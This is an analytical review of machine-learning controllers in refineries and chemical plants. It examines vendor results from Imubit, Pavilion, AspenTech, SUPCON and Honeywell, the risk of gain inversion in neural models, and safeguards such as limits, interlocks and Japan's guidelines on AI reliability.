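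### Big West Oil starts with a simple column

Big West's refinery in North Salt Lake City can process 36,000 barrels of crude oil a day. Its data historian had compressed the data so heavily that training a model on it would have been difficult. Legrande and McCloud report that the refinery had to change how it stored data before the project could proceed.

They do not say how long that took or how the team then found enough history. New storage settings preserve detail only in data recorded after the change, while the article recommends many years of records. Imubit now tells refiners on its website to send their data as it is, because gaps and noise are normal. Big West's experience suggests that compression is a harder problem, since engineers can filter out noise but cannot restore readings lost when the historian compressed the data.

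Big West mainly wanted to get more from its FCC, but the first controller went on the debutaniser, a column that separates light gases called olefins from the FCC's gasoline. The column was too small and ran close to flooding, so operators often had to hold back the whole FCC.

The controller adjusts the heat at the bottom of the column and the temperature at the top. It has to balance two specifications, according to Buenemann, an Imubit marketing manager who summarised a 2024 webinar by Legrande. Five-carbon molecules can make up at most 5% of the olefins, but sending more of them into the gasoline raises its vapour pressure, which also has a limit.

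Legrande and McCloud report that throughput rose by 2%, which let the FCC convert more oil, and that less of the valuable gasoline ended up in the olefins. They give no baseline period and no correction for changes in feed. The increase is plausible for a column that operators had run cautiously to avoid flooding, but it is small enough that a change in feed or weather could have contributed.

The column's historical data was also good to learn from, because operators used to change one setting, wait a few hours for the results and then change the other. That is close to an informal step test, and it should have made the effects of the two settings easier to separate than if operators had always changed both together.

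The controller's simple job helped win over the operators. With only two settings to watch, they could understand why the controller moved each one, and they saw the column improve within a day or two. Senior operators had checked the model's predictions during development, and Imubit trained the staff before the controller went live. Legrande and McCloud advise building the deepest trust with operators, because operators can turn the controller off. A more ambitious first project on the FCC might have made more money, but operators would have found it harder to tell a clever move from a bad one.

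Engagement is the vendors' term for the share of time that a controller is switched on. Buenemann reports engagement "well beyond" Big West's goal of 85% but doesn't give the figure. A controller that just met that goal would be off about 55 days a year. ENEOS Materials reported engagement of more than 95% at Yokkaichi.

Operators also learned from the controller that small, simultaneous adjustments worked better than their old method, and the practice spread to parts of the refinery that had no learned controller. This is good for the refinery, but it makes later results harder to interpret, because the next controller will be compared with operators who have already improved by learning from the first.

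### Diesel, the riser and operator training

Big West's diesel has to stay above a minimum flash point. A column called a stripper removes light naphtha, which would lower the flash point. The column often flooded, and the laboratory measured the flash point only three or four times a day, so operators aimed 5°F to 10°F above the minimum. As a result, some potential diesel ended up in the naphtha.

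The team built an inferential model that continuously estimates the flash point, and a controller that adjusts temperatures at the top and bottom of the stripper. The flash point then varied less, and operators gradually lowered their target. Legrande and McCloud report that this cut the excess over the minimum flash point by about 4°F to 5°F. For example, if the minimum was 125°F and operators had been aiming for 133°F, they could now aim for about 128.5°F.

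The reduction reported in the 2024 webinar was smaller, from a margin of 5 degrees to 3. Operators may have lowered the target further over the following year, which would fit their gradual approach. But the starting margin differs between the accounts, so they may not measure quite the same thing.

A live estimate in place of occasional laboratory tests, a steadier column, and people's decision to accept a smaller margin all contributed to this result. The live estimate might have justified part of the reduction even if operators had kept control of the stripper. Legrande and McCloud do not separate the effects.

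The third controller adjusted the FCC's riser temperature. Operators had changed that temperature only about once a week, so five years of records would contain roughly 260 changes. Buenemann reports that the yield of liquid products initially rose by 0.6% on average. Changes at the crude tower then altered the FCC's feed, the improvement slowed, and the team retrained the model. Imubit was confident that the gain would return.

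Neither company seems to have reported whether it did. The 2025 joint article covers the debutaniser and the diesel stripper in detail but gives no yield result for the riser. A later version of Buenemann's post, *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, omits the refinery's name and the size of the gains, but it includes the lesson that a lasting change in feed is a reason to retrain. The episode is the best evidence from Big West that the weakness of learning from historical data matters in practice.

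Big West also uses the cloud models to train operators, who compete to get the best economic result after a simulated change in feed or loss of cooling. The models cost less than a conventional training simulator and match the refinery's own equipment more closely. They suit training in everyday optimisation better than training for emergencies, because severe upsets are rare in the records and the models may simulate them incorrectly.

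### Crackers, a furnace and an ageing catalyst

Imubit has published several other cases without naming the customer. Hwang and Mukund described an FCC in 2022. Imubit's *Hydrocracker Yield Improvement* covers a unit that uses hydrogen to break down heavy oil, and Tan's 2026 article adds three more cases.

| Unit | Variables adjusted | Period | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, 90,000–105,000 barrels a day | Total feed, reactor temperature, several feed sources | Two months | Operation without the controller at equal feed rates | $0.53 a barrel |
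| Hydrocracker, 115,000 barrels a day | Average catalyst-bed temperatures in two stages | Two months | Period with similar constraints, under APC | $8–12 million a year |
| FCC using catalyst additives | Additive rates, reactor severity | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No figure for this site |
| Furnace at a European refinery | Firing and flow through each set of tubes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 33% less downtime |
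| Reactor at a specialty chemical producer | Feed composition, severity | Catalyst's life | Undisclosed | About 1.9% more yield |

The 2022 FCC data provide the clearest comparison. Hwang and Mukund grouped them by feed rate, from about 72,000 to 82,000 barrels a day, so that a higher feed rate would not be mistaken for better control. At those rates, a gain of $0.53 a barrel comes to roughly $40,000 a day, which agrees with the gain shown in a separate chart for one sample period.

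Conditions may have differed even when feed rates were equal. The unit was fouling unusually fast, and its catalyst formulation changed to one missing from the original training data, so Imubit retrained the model several months later. It is also unclear whether the hours without the controller came from the same two months. If they did, operators may have switched it off when the unit was in trouble, which would make those hours look worse than the rest even if the controller had no effect.

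The controller sometimes departed from the refinery's usual approach. In one example, it reduced the feed to allow a higher reactor temperature, and the calculated profit rose. An operator told to maximise feed would probably have done the opposite.

Imubit's published figures for the hydrocracker are inconsistent. The company reports a gain of almost $1.50 a barrel and an annual value of $8 million to $12 million, assuming the controller is on 80% of the time. But $1.50 a barrel on 115,000 barrels a day, for 80% of the year, would be about $50 million a year. The annual figure equals $0.24 to $0.36 a barrel, which is much closer to Imubit's results elsewhere. The $1.50 may describe a short period or a different kind of barrel, so the annual value is the safer number to use.

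In the first of Tan's cases, a refinery was using two additives to get more propylene while keeping the share of iso-butene in a gas stream above a minimum. Years of experiments had given inconsistent results. In the model, a hotter riser made more iso-butene but increased the other gases by a larger percentage, which may explain the inconsistency. For example, if the stream grows from 100 tonnes with 15 of iso-butene to 120 tonnes with 16.8, iso-butene output rises by 12% while its share falls from 15% to 14%.

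That explanation is useful, and engineers could test it with a laboratory analysis. The economic result is less informative because Tan gives a gain of about $0.25 a barrel "across comparable FCC deployments" rather than at this refinery.

In the furnace case, a model forecast how quickly deposits would build up inside the tubes, and operators used the forecasts to adjust the firing and the flows. This is not closed-loop control, although Imubit lists the 33% reduction prominently on a web page about closed-loop control. The refinery had been having several unplanned furnace shutdowns a year, so a fall from three to two of similar length would produce that reduction.

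At the chemical producer, the controller had to balance current yield against catalyst life, because running the reactor harder makes more product at first but wears out the catalyst sooner. One or two hours of data are too few to show this wear, so Imubit extended the model's window to five days and used the trend in yield as a sign of it. The controller ran the reactor harder while the catalyst was fresh and more gently as it aged.

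Tan attributes the 1.9% gain entirely to better control of wear and feed. This is hard to establish, because a chart in the article shows a catalyst cycle lasting a year, and each new batch of catalyst may perform differently. The article does not report how many cycles the comparison covered.

Some named refiners have reported results at industry events, and an Imubit engineer listed several in PTQ (2025). Delek US reported that the average temperature at which 90% of its diesel has boiled off moved 0.5°F closer to the product's limit. Marathon Petroleum's Garyville refinery had 25% fewer suboptimal cycles in its coke drums, where the heaviest oil turns into solid coke. The list gives no dates or lengths for the comparisons.

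### Preem's missing results

Preem, Sweden's largest fuel company, announced a partnership with Imubit in February 2025 to put a closed-loop controller on the FCC at its Lysekil refinery. According to Imubit (2025), the aims were to make the unit more efficient, reduce emissions and save fuel.

No measured results from the Preem partnership appear to have been published. In late 2026, Imubit listed Preem under the heading "Results", but the entry only repeats the partnership's aims and doesn't confirm that the controller has entered closed loop. If the one published timeline is representative, hydrocracker customers typically needed six months to reach that stage, so it is reasonable to expect an update by now.

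### Counting controllers and cents

Imubit's overall figures have changed since 2024. The first row below comes from PCN Europe's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* (2024), and the July 2026 row comes from Tan's conference slides, *AI Platform for Industrial Coordinated Operating Strategies* (2026).

| Date | All applications | In closed loop | Refining gain per barrel |
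|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Not stated | Over 90 | $0.30–0.50 |
| July 2026 | Over 250 | Over 100 | $0.25–0.40 |
| Late 2026 | Not stated | Over 100 | $0.25 |

At $0.25 a barrel, a unit processing 100,000 barrels a day would gain about $9 million a year. Imubit has not explained the decline from 2024, which might reflect lower refining margins, less profitable units among the newer projects or more cautious reporting. The company also gives the same $0.25 figure for refining in general, for FCCs in Tan's article, and for "Distillate System Optimization" on another Imubit page. Without the number of sites behind each figure, readers can't tell whether it is an average, a typical result or a single case.

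The slides also suggest that well over half of Imubit's applications do not run in closed loop. Some may be advisory, and others may be inferentials or models that engineers use for planning. The number of closed-loop applications has grown little in two years, from over 90 to over 100, although the actual increase could be larger because these figures are rounded.

These totals don't show how many hours each controller runs, how many variables it adjusts or how many controllers share one refinery. Big West's debutaniser controller, which adjusts two settings, presumably counts the same as one for a whole FCC. Imubit also doesn't say whether it stops counting a controller that a customer has switched off for good, so the "deployed" total may include controllers no longer in use.

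## Which other neural controllers have run plants, before and since?

Neural networks were helping to run chemical plants in closed loop in the 1990s, more than twenty years before the trial at Yokkaichi. The best-known early product was Process Perfecter, from Pavilion Technologies of Austin, Texas. It used MPC, with a neural network supplying part of the process model. Rockwell Automation bought Pavilion in 2007 and later sold its software as Pavilion8.

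### A polyethylene reactor in Texas

Most MPC programs use a linear model, in which doubling a move doubles its effect. That is good enough for a unit that stays near one operating point. But a polymer reactor makes many grades of plastic, and the same move can have a much larger effect on one grade than on another.

*Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, by Piche, Keeler and colleagues, describes a reactor of this kind at Chevron Chemical's Cedar Bayou plant in Texas. It made about 230,000 tons of polyethylene a year, and some effects varied by a factor of 10 or more across its operating range. The plant changed grades every few days, and the reactor made plastic below prime quality for several hours during each change.

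Process Perfecter splits the model in two. A neural network learns from the plant's records where each output finally settles for a given set of inputs. A linear equation then describes how the output gets there:

yₜ = −a₁yₜ₋₁ − a₂yₜ₋₂ + b₁uₜ₋d₋₁ + b₂uₜ₋d₋₂

Here y is the output, u is the input, d is the delay before the input has any effect, and engineers fit the other four numbers to data. The network also gives each input's strength at the start and end of a grade change, and the program interpolates linearly between the two. If an extra kilogram of hydrogen raises an output by 0.2 at the old grade and by 2 at the new one, the program uses 1.1 at the halfway point. As in other MPC programs, an optimiser then uses the combined model to choose setpoints.

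The split suits the data that plants have. Years of records show where a reactor settles for each grade, but they show less about how it responds to a single adjustment, because other controllers were acting at the same time. Pavilion normally got that information from a plant test at one operating point. At Cedar Bayou, engineers skipped the test and relied on two years of records and their knowledge of the process. Imubit now offers refiners a similar way to avoid plant tests.

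Piche and colleagues, who all worked for Pavilion, report that the controller halved the average time for a grade change, ended unscheduled shutdowns and halved the variance of the melt index, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows. Halving the variance reduces the typical deviation by only 29%. The controller had been on line for two years and operators had accepted it. Like many vendor reports from the 2020s, the paper does not rule out other changes at the plant as causes of these improvements.

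### How common were they?

For *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (2003), Qin and Badgwell asked vendors how many MPC applications they had installed. The answers, which began arriving in mid-1999, included 93 applications with nonlinear models.

| Vendor | Nonlinear applications | Basis of the nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Pavilion Technologies | 43 | Neural network |
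| Continental Controls | 36 | Polynomial |
| Aspen Technology | 6 | Neural network |
| DOT Products | 5 | Physics and chemistry |
| Adersa | 3 | Physics and chemistry |

The chemical industry had 22 of these applications, polymers 21, air and gas processing 18, refining 13, food processing 9 and utilities 7. One was in pulp and paper, and the vendors did not classify the other two. Pavilion accounted for all 13 in refining and 15 of the 21 in polymers.

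Neural networks were therefore part of 49 applications, just over half of the nonlinear total. But the vendors also reported 4,542 linear applications, so only about 1% of the MPC applications in the survey used a neural network. The nonlinear controllers were also usually smaller. The one at Cedar Bayou had 7 inputs and 5 outputs, while AspenTech reported a linear controller with 283 inputs and 603 outputs on an olefins plant.

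These counts are rough because each vendor decided what to count as one application, and the survey left out controllers that customers had built with licensed software. Piche and colleagues put Pavilion's total at more than 50, perhaps because they counted later. Still, the counts are large enough to show that closed-loop neural networks were an established, if uncommon, technology by 2000.

### A good fit with the wrong slope

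A network can match a plant's records closely and still be a poor guide for a controller. A controller needs accurate predictions of the output, but it also needs the right gain, which is the eventual change in the output when an input rises by one unit. *Computer Method and Apparatus for Constraining a Non-Linear Approximator*, an AspenTech patent (Turner, Guiver and colleagues, 2008), points out that ordinary training makes the predictions as accurate as possible but does little to make the gain accurate. Where data is sparse, the network's curve can take almost any path between two operating points that it fits well.

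Suppose that in a reactor, each extra kilogram of hydrogen an hour raises the melt index by 0.5. One grade uses 10 kg an hour and has a melt index of 5, and another uses 20 kg and has a melt index of 10. The plant has thousands of readings near those two points and very few in between. A network trained on them predicts the melt index of both grades correctly, but between them its prediction rises to 8.2 at 13 kg, falls to 6.8 at 17 kg and then rises to 10.

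During a change from the first grade to the second, the hydrogen flow reaches 15 kg. The true melt index is 7.5 and the network also predicts 7.5, so checking its predictions would reveal no error. But the network's curve slopes downwards at that point, with a gain of −0.5. The melt index still has to rise by 2.5, so a controller using this gain calculates a move of 2.5 ÷ (−0.5) = −5 kg. It cuts the hydrogen to 10 kg when it should have added 5 kg, and the melt index falls back to 5.

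A gain close to zero also makes the calculated move far too large. At a flow of 13 kg an hour, near the top of the false hump, the network's gain is −0.02. The true melt index there is 6.5, which is 3.5 below the target, so the same calculation calls for cutting the flow by 175 kg an hour. Limits on the size of each move would prevent such a large cut, but the flow would still move in the wrong direction.

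The reversal of sign is called gain inversion. Turner and Guiver warn in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* that it makes valves close when they should open, and they list it among ten reasons for never using neural networks in a control system that directly affects a plant.

Turner and Guiver worked for AspenTech, a competitor of Pavilion that was promoting an alternative. AspenTech had also sold its own neural controller, Aspen Target, and Qin and Badgwell list earlier work by both Turner and Guiver among the references for it. Turner and Guiver's mathematical criticism is sound. They also argue that a neural network in a controller at best has no effect, because engineers have to suppress it to protect the plant, but Pavilion's results at Cedar Bayou suggest that a restrained network could still be useful.

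### Limits on the gain

According to Qin and Badgwell, Aspen Target calculated a confidence index for its predictions while the plant was running. When the index fell too low, the program gradually turned off the neural part of the model and relied on the linear part.

Pavilion let engineers set limits on the gain. In the hydrogen example, they know that more hydrogen always raises the melt index, so they might set a minimum gain of 0.25. At 15 kg the controller would then use 0.25 instead of −0.5, and add 10 kg. This change is in the right direction but twice as large as necessary, so the controller would have to correct the overshoot as new measurements arrived. Piche and colleagues add that the limits helped win over engineers used to linear MPC, because they could decide how much nonlinearity to allow.

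Another approach, proposed by Hartman (2000) in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints*, is to apply the limits while the network is learning. Turner and Guiver object that this method checks the gain at only a tiny sample of the possible inputs, so an inversion could remain elsewhere. A later patent, *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*, instead limits the nonlinear part of its model to at most one bend for each input, which rules out a curve with both a hump and a dip.

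AspenTech's bounded derivative network builds the limits into the formula. An ordinary network often adds up many S-shaped tanh curves, each of which stays between −1 and 1. Turner and Guiver use a sum of this kind for the gain and integrate it to get the output. A simple case from their paper is

y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x

which has the slope

dy/dx = tanh x + 1.1

Since tanh x stays between −1 and 1, the slope stays between 0.1 and 2.1, so it remains positive however far x moves from the training data. When x is large in either direction, the curve is almost a straight line. In a network with many such units, engineers can calculate limits on the gain from the weights and enforce them throughout training.

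This guarantee also limits the model, because a network restricted to positive gains cannot represent a process whose gain actually changes sign. In a catalytic cracker, for example, a hotter riser makes more gasoline up to a point, after which the extra heat breaks gasoline down into gas. Turner and Guiver call their network a universal approximator, meaning that it can fit any continuous relationship. The AspenTech patent says the invention is not one, which is more accurate once the limits are in place. Engineers also have to choose the correct sign, since a mistake would invert the gain throughout the model.

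Limiting each gain separately can also miss problems that arise when inputs act together. Suppose one unit of hydrogen and one unit of a second feed each raise the melt index by 1, and in the model they raise the plastic's density by 1 and 1.01 respectively. To increase the melt index by 1 without changing the density, the controller would have to add 101 units of hydrogen and remove 100 of the other feed. Each gain looks reasonable, but the two inputs have such similar effects that the calculated moves are absurd. Turner and Guiver raise this objection against neural networks and claim that their own design avoids it. Yet the equations in their paper limit each gain separately, which does not guarantee sensible moves with several inputs and outputs.

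Even so, the design went into service. Turner and Guiver report more than 30 polymer applications and name a SABIC polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany. SABIC's IT manager, Jan Versteeg, confirms in their paper that the controller was managing product quality "round the clock", and credits it with faster grade changes and less off-spec material. He gives no figures, and the grade changes shown in the paper are simulated.

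Polymer plants continued to use neural and other nonlinear controllers. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014) describes a controller, built with AspenTech software, that had been setting reactor temperatures in continuous closed loop since October 2012. AspenTech's current product for such plants, *Aspen Nonlinear Controller*, also automates start-ups and shutdowns, which ENEOS excluded from its system at Kawasaki.

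### Model or policy?

The older controllers and the newer ones both use machine learning, but they give it different jobs.

| System | What the learned part does | What chooses each move |
|---|---|---|
| Process Perfecter | Predicts where the plant will settle | An optimiser |
| Kawasaki | Forecasts important readings | A search program |
| Imubit | One network simulates the unit, another controls it | The second network |
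| Yokkaichi | Chooses valve moves | The learned policy |

Engineers can inspect and limit the gain of a neural model inside an optimiser while the plant is running. A policy trained by reinforcement learning maps sensor readings directly to control moves, so it has no separate gain to limit. Engineers can still restrict its moves, but to correct what the policy has learned about the process, they have to fix the simulator and retrain it.

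Suppose a policy had learned in a simulator with the same false hump as in the hydrogen example, and the plant was running at 15 kg of hydrogen with a melt index of 7.5. To raise the melt index to 8, the policy could learn to cut the hydrogen to 13.9 kg, because the simulated melt index there is 8. The real melt index would fall to just under 7. Gain inversion is therefore still a risk for controllers trained in a neural simulator. Imubit describes an expert review of each response, which is partly a check for this problem.

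Closed-loop control with a neural network predates the 2020s, so Yokkaichi's claim to be a first depends on two narrower features that Process Perfecter lacked: reinforcement learning produced the policy, and the policy sets the valves directly.

The Kawasaki system is harder to distinguish from its predecessors because it also uses a learned model to search for good moves. Pavilion had already applied its controller to a catalytic cracker, so the approach was not new to refining either. The Kawasaki crude unit has 24 controlled readings, compared with 5 for the Cedar Bayou reactor, but AspenTech's linear controller had far more in 1999. If Kawasaki was a first, it was probably the first crude unit under this kind of control, or the first to rely so heavily on a learned model for its forecasts.

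### SUPCON's autonomous plants

Among other suppliers, SUPCON, an automation company in Hangzhou, has made the most ambitious recent claim. SUPCON (2026) describes an "autonomous operating plant", built around its Time-series Pre-trained Transformer (TPT) and its control system, that completes the whole loop from identifying a problem to carrying out a decision. TPT is a large neural network of the type used in chatbots, trained on plant measurements instead of text.

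SUPCON has made closed-loop claims since it launched TPT in 2024. The launch announcement, published in Affaritaliani, mentions closed-loop production and lists chlor-alkali, power and petrochemical plants as areas of use. According to ManufacturingTomorrow's *SUPCON Showcases the Path to Autonomous Operations with Software-defined Controls* (2026), SUPCON's optimisation software feeds decisions back into control systems "without manual intervention". That would be closed-loop control, but the article doesn't name any plant where it happens.

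Gai and Zou (2026) report in a stockbroker's note that the Hubei Xingrui chlor-alkali plant, part of the Xingfa Group, has the first fully autonomous operating system of this kind. The plant's staffing requirement fell from 260 people to 80, construction costs were over 40 million yuan lower, and overall economic benefit rose by 1% to 3%.

This is the strongest lead among the newer claims, but the note is a secondhand account written for investors. Its figures also include the effects of much more than a learned controller. SUPCON's control system cuts cabling and equipment space, which could explain the construction saving. Ordinary automation or reorganised work could explain much of the fall in staffing. Comparing Xingrui with Yokkaichi would require knowing which valves or setpoints TPT writes to, and how much of the time.

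SUPCON's results elsewhere mostly concern monitoring. 中财网's *中控技术工业AI落地提速 赋能流程工业智能化升级* (2026) reports that customers including Wanhua Chemical and Sinopec's Zhenhai refinery had 50% fewer alarms, more than 95% accuracy in early warnings, and gains of over 10 million yuan a year. A system that only advised operators could achieve all of these. The headline of PR Newswire's November announcement, *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026), describes Jingbo Petrochemical as "moving towards" autonomous operation, which suggests that the company had not yet achieved it.

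SUPCON's founder, Jian Chu, is more cautious than the company's marketing. He says in *A Pathway to Industrial AI for Process Industry* that TPT's applications have shown "a possibility" that AI could replace APC and the optimisation software above it.

### Honeywell and Borouge

Published sources describe Honeywell's project with the plastics producer Borouge at Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, as a pilot. In June 2025 the companies announced plans for a proof of concept, according to *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025). They presented it as a step towards the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale operation.

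Borouge announced in January 2026 that the proof of concept, run in a live production environment, was complete. *Honeywell powers industry first AI autonomous energy facility* (2026) reports that the results indicated the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%. That figure is a projection, so it is not comparable to measured savings such as the steam figure from Yokkaichi.

In 2026 Honeywell introduced the resulting product, Experion Cognition. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* quotes a Honeywell executive who says the product brings autonomous control rooms "into production", but it also calls the Ruwais work a live proof of concept. The software is meant to detect abnormal situations and act for the operator to help resolve them, rather than adjust a column every few minutes during normal running.

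It is also unclear how much of that job the software did by itself at Ruwais. ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais* describes a product that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Its only measured result from pilots is for a related tool, which predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms. Such warnings could be valuable, but the tool could give them without controlling the plant.

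Some other products with similar labels only advise plant staff. For example, the Texas company ControlRooms launched an "agentic" system for chemical plants in September 2026. Its agents detect problems earlier and help staff resolve them, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*.

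## What safeguards do vendors and operators describe?

A closed-loop controller will sometimes act on a false reading or respond badly to unfamiliar conditions, so other safeguards have to keep its mistakes from doing harm. Control Global quotes Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials as saying that at Yokkaichi "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Yokogawa, ENEOS and Imubit describe several other barriers, usually in a line or two each.

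### A stuck level sensor

Suppose a column's steam valve is 45% open and the liquid at the bottom is steady at 55%, slightly above its target of 50%. The level sensor then sticks at 55%. The controller opens the valve another 3 points every 15 minutes to boil off the excess, and it keeps doing so because the reading never changes. Each extra point of opening lowers the real level by 1 percentage point an hour. If nothing stops the controller, the level falls to 10% in a little over two and a half hours, and the reboiler starts to run short of liquid.

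This case is only an illustration. A real controller would also read temperatures and flows, which might limit its actions. A PID loop could make the same mistake.

### Limits on what the controller can do

Control Global reports that "rule-based limits" constrained the Yokkaichi controller. In 2021, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes recorded that both Japanese projects similarly aimed to keep the AI's output within the range the equipment can safely tolerate.

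According to Imubit's *AI technology for the most complex refinery processes*, operators can change the controller's constraints and the size of its moves from the control room, but engineers decide how far operators can change the constraints. For example, an engineer might let operators set the maximum reboiler temperature anywhere between 140°C and 150°C. Imubit's *Automate real-time process adjustments* adds that operators make these changes in real time, around the clock.

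In the stuck-sensor example, a rule that keeps the steam valve between 30% and 60% open would stop the controller from opening it further after five moves. But 60% is still too much steam, so the level reaches 10% after three and a half hours. With a range of 40% to 50%, it would take about nine hours. Neither rule detects the fault, because every valve position is permitted. The limits only delay the fault's effects, and the length of the delay depends on their values, which the companies have not published. Tighter limits could also stop the controller from adding steam when the supply of waste heat suddenly drops.

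### Alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown

At Yokkaichi, the existing DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active. Yokogawa adds that the DCS works with the plant's emergency shutdown devices and its fire and gas systems. Yokogawa also relies on the DCS's existing safety functions at Fadhili. The ministries' diagram for Kawasaki shows interlocks and safety valves alongside the AI. Imubit's two web pages do not mention interlocks or emergency shutdown, presumably because those belong to the refinery.

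Whether these protections would catch the stuck sensor depends on which sensors they use. A low-level alarm set at 20% would not sound if it used the same sensor, and an interlock using that sensor would not trip. Engineers can program a DCS to raise an alarm when a signal stops changing, since a real level always fluctuates a little, but none of the companies mentions such an alarm. A safety instrumented system with its own level switch would shut off the steam through its own valve at 10%, regardless of the controller's output.

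Yokogawa also lists "same safety as conventional systems" among the benefits of FKDPP, on the grounds that the algorithm is robust and connects directly to existing control systems. The connection keeps the existing protections in place, but it does not show that the controller will require them as rarely as the operators did. This matters because protections sometimes fail. Suppose a shutdown system fails once in every 50 times it is needed. If operators cause a situation that requires a shutdown once every ten years, the plant will be left unprotected in such a situation about once in 500 years. If a controller causes one every year, that will happen about once in 50 years with the same shutdown system.

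### Switching the controller off

Operators at Yokkaichi can stop the AI and return to conventional DCS operation. Big West's operators can also turn their controllers off, and according to PTQ, their training covered how to set constraints and interpret the controller's adjustments. Imubit's control-room screens show the controller's planned moves, so operators can object before a move happens.

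In the example, an operator who distrusts the level reading can stop the controller at any time. But switching to manual does not repair the sensor, and an operator who still believes the reading may also add steam. The operator has to check the level another way, such as by reading a second instrument or asking a colleague at the column.

Automating the valve adjustments also makes the fault harder to notice. An operator who adjusted the valves every 15 minutes would have looked at the level 14 times in three and a half hours. Someone supervising a trusted controller may look much less often, and may mistake a perfectly flat level for excellent control.

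At Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, operators make the final decision on plant settings. The company's COMPAS software calculates efficient settings for plants in Marl and Antwerp and shows them on a dashboard. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. Some savings are therefore possible without closed-loop control, although this figure comes from different plants than the closed-loop results and doesn't measure what closed-loop control would have added.

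### When the AI itself breaks down

Yokogawa and JSR reported "planned responses" and an established system for dealing with malfunctions of the AI, but did not describe the responses. The plan would presumably cover a crashed computer or a broken connection, because the Yokkaichi controller exchanged data with the DCS through separate interface software. When the signal disappears, a DCS can hold the valves in place or call an operator. Holding the valves is safe for a while, unless the waste heat is changing quickly.

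Such a plan would probably not help with the stuck sensor, because the computer and the connection still work and the controller is acting as it was trained to, but on a wrong reading.

Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a new version of its distributed control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the learned controller now runs inside the field control station, which also runs the ordinary loops, and operators monitor it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop.

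Running the learned controller in the same station as the conventional loops should remove one connection that could fail and make the controller more familiar to operators. But a fault in the station could affect both, unless a backup station takes over. The shared setup also makes the technology easier to buy for plants that lack JSR's experience, so the details of the safeguards matter more than they did for one closely watched column.

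### Separating the live controller from the cloud

PTQ reports that the copy of the controller at Big West's refinery is "fully isolated" from the cloud system used for training and development. Engineers experimenting in the cloud therefore can't accidentally change the live controller, and an intruder in the cloud system should have no direct route to the plant.

Imubit describes the on-site network as "air-gapped", which normally means it has no connection to other networks, but the company also offers remote monitoring with production data from the plant. A one-way outbound connection would fit both the monitoring and Imubit's statement that no data ever enters the control network. However, Imubit also says planning staff feed current prices directly into the neural network, so either the prices enter the control network by some route or someone types them in on site. New versions of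 the controller must also enter the network, and Imubit's pages do not describe who checks them beforehand.

Isolation does nothing about the stuck sensor. An engineer watching remotely might spot the flat line, but would have to phone the control room.

### A warning of unfamiliar conditions

According to the ministries' 2021 summary, the Kawasaki system should also display the message "this is an unknown field" when current conditions lie outside its training. The developers aimed to limit how often it wrongly classed unfamiliar conditions as familiar, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

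This warning is a useful safeguard because it could act before anything reaches an alarm limit. How well it handles a stuck sensor would depend on its design. If a level sensor stuck at 55%, a check on each reading separately would not flag it, because 55% is an ordinary level. A check on combinations of readings might detect that the steam valve had opened by 15 points while the level reading had not moved. ENEOS has not published how the warning works, whether it went into service, or whether the system hands control back to an operator when the warning appears.

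| Protection | Yokkaichi | Fadhili | Kawasaki | Imubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on output | Rule-based | – | Safe operating range (2021 design) | Set by operators and engineers |
| Alarms, interlocks, shutdown | Existing systems stay active | Existing DCS safety functions | Interlocks and safety valves | – |
| Operator can stop it | Yes | – | – | Yes, at Big West |
| Plan for AI malfunction | Yes, contents undisclosed | – | – | – |
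| Isolation from training copy | – | – | – | Yes |
| Warning of unfamiliar conditions | – | – | Yes (2021 design) | – |

A dash means the company accounts discussed above do not mention the protection, though the plant may still have it. Fadhili, for example, almost certainly has a way to switch the agents off.

### Japan's guidelines on AI reliability

Japan's main official guidance for assessing these systems is *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. It revises a first edition from November 2020 and responds to concerns like those of one plant owner, which told the council that it would leave only non-critical equipment to AI because nobody had assessed the technology's reliability well enough.

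The guidelines are not a licensing scheme. A Fire and Disaster Management Agency notice of 30 March 2021 sent them to local authorities as advice. They divide reliability into three kinds of quality, which the Kawasaki project illustrates:

- Quality in use is what the whole system has to achieve. At Kawasaki, one requirement was never to operate the equipment beyond its design limits.
- External quality is what the AI component has to do to make that possible, such as keeping its output within a safe range.
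- Internal quality concerns how the team builds and maintains the AI. Its eight headings cover the data, the model, the software and upkeep. For instance, the team has to identify situations that the AI will not handle, and a failed sensor might be one of them.

External quality consists of performance and risk avoidance. Assessors assign risk avoidance a level of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, and higher levels have stricter requirements for internal quality.

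Hazard studies help to set that level. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a plant section by section, asking what could cause a deviation such as "low level" and what would happen next. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists a clearer link to such studies as the first change in the 2021 edition. Assessors can use a simple table if the study shows that the AI neither starts a dangerous sequence nor passes one on, or if separate, proven safety systems keep the plant safe whatever the AI does.

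The stuck-sensor example would fail the first test, because the controller responds to a false reading by supplying too much steam. The team would have to rely on the second test and show that the separate level switch was good enough.

The table combines the worst likely result of a wrong output with the part that people play:

| Worst likely result | AI acts directly | A person confirms the AI's decision | AI only informs a person |
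|---|---|---|---|
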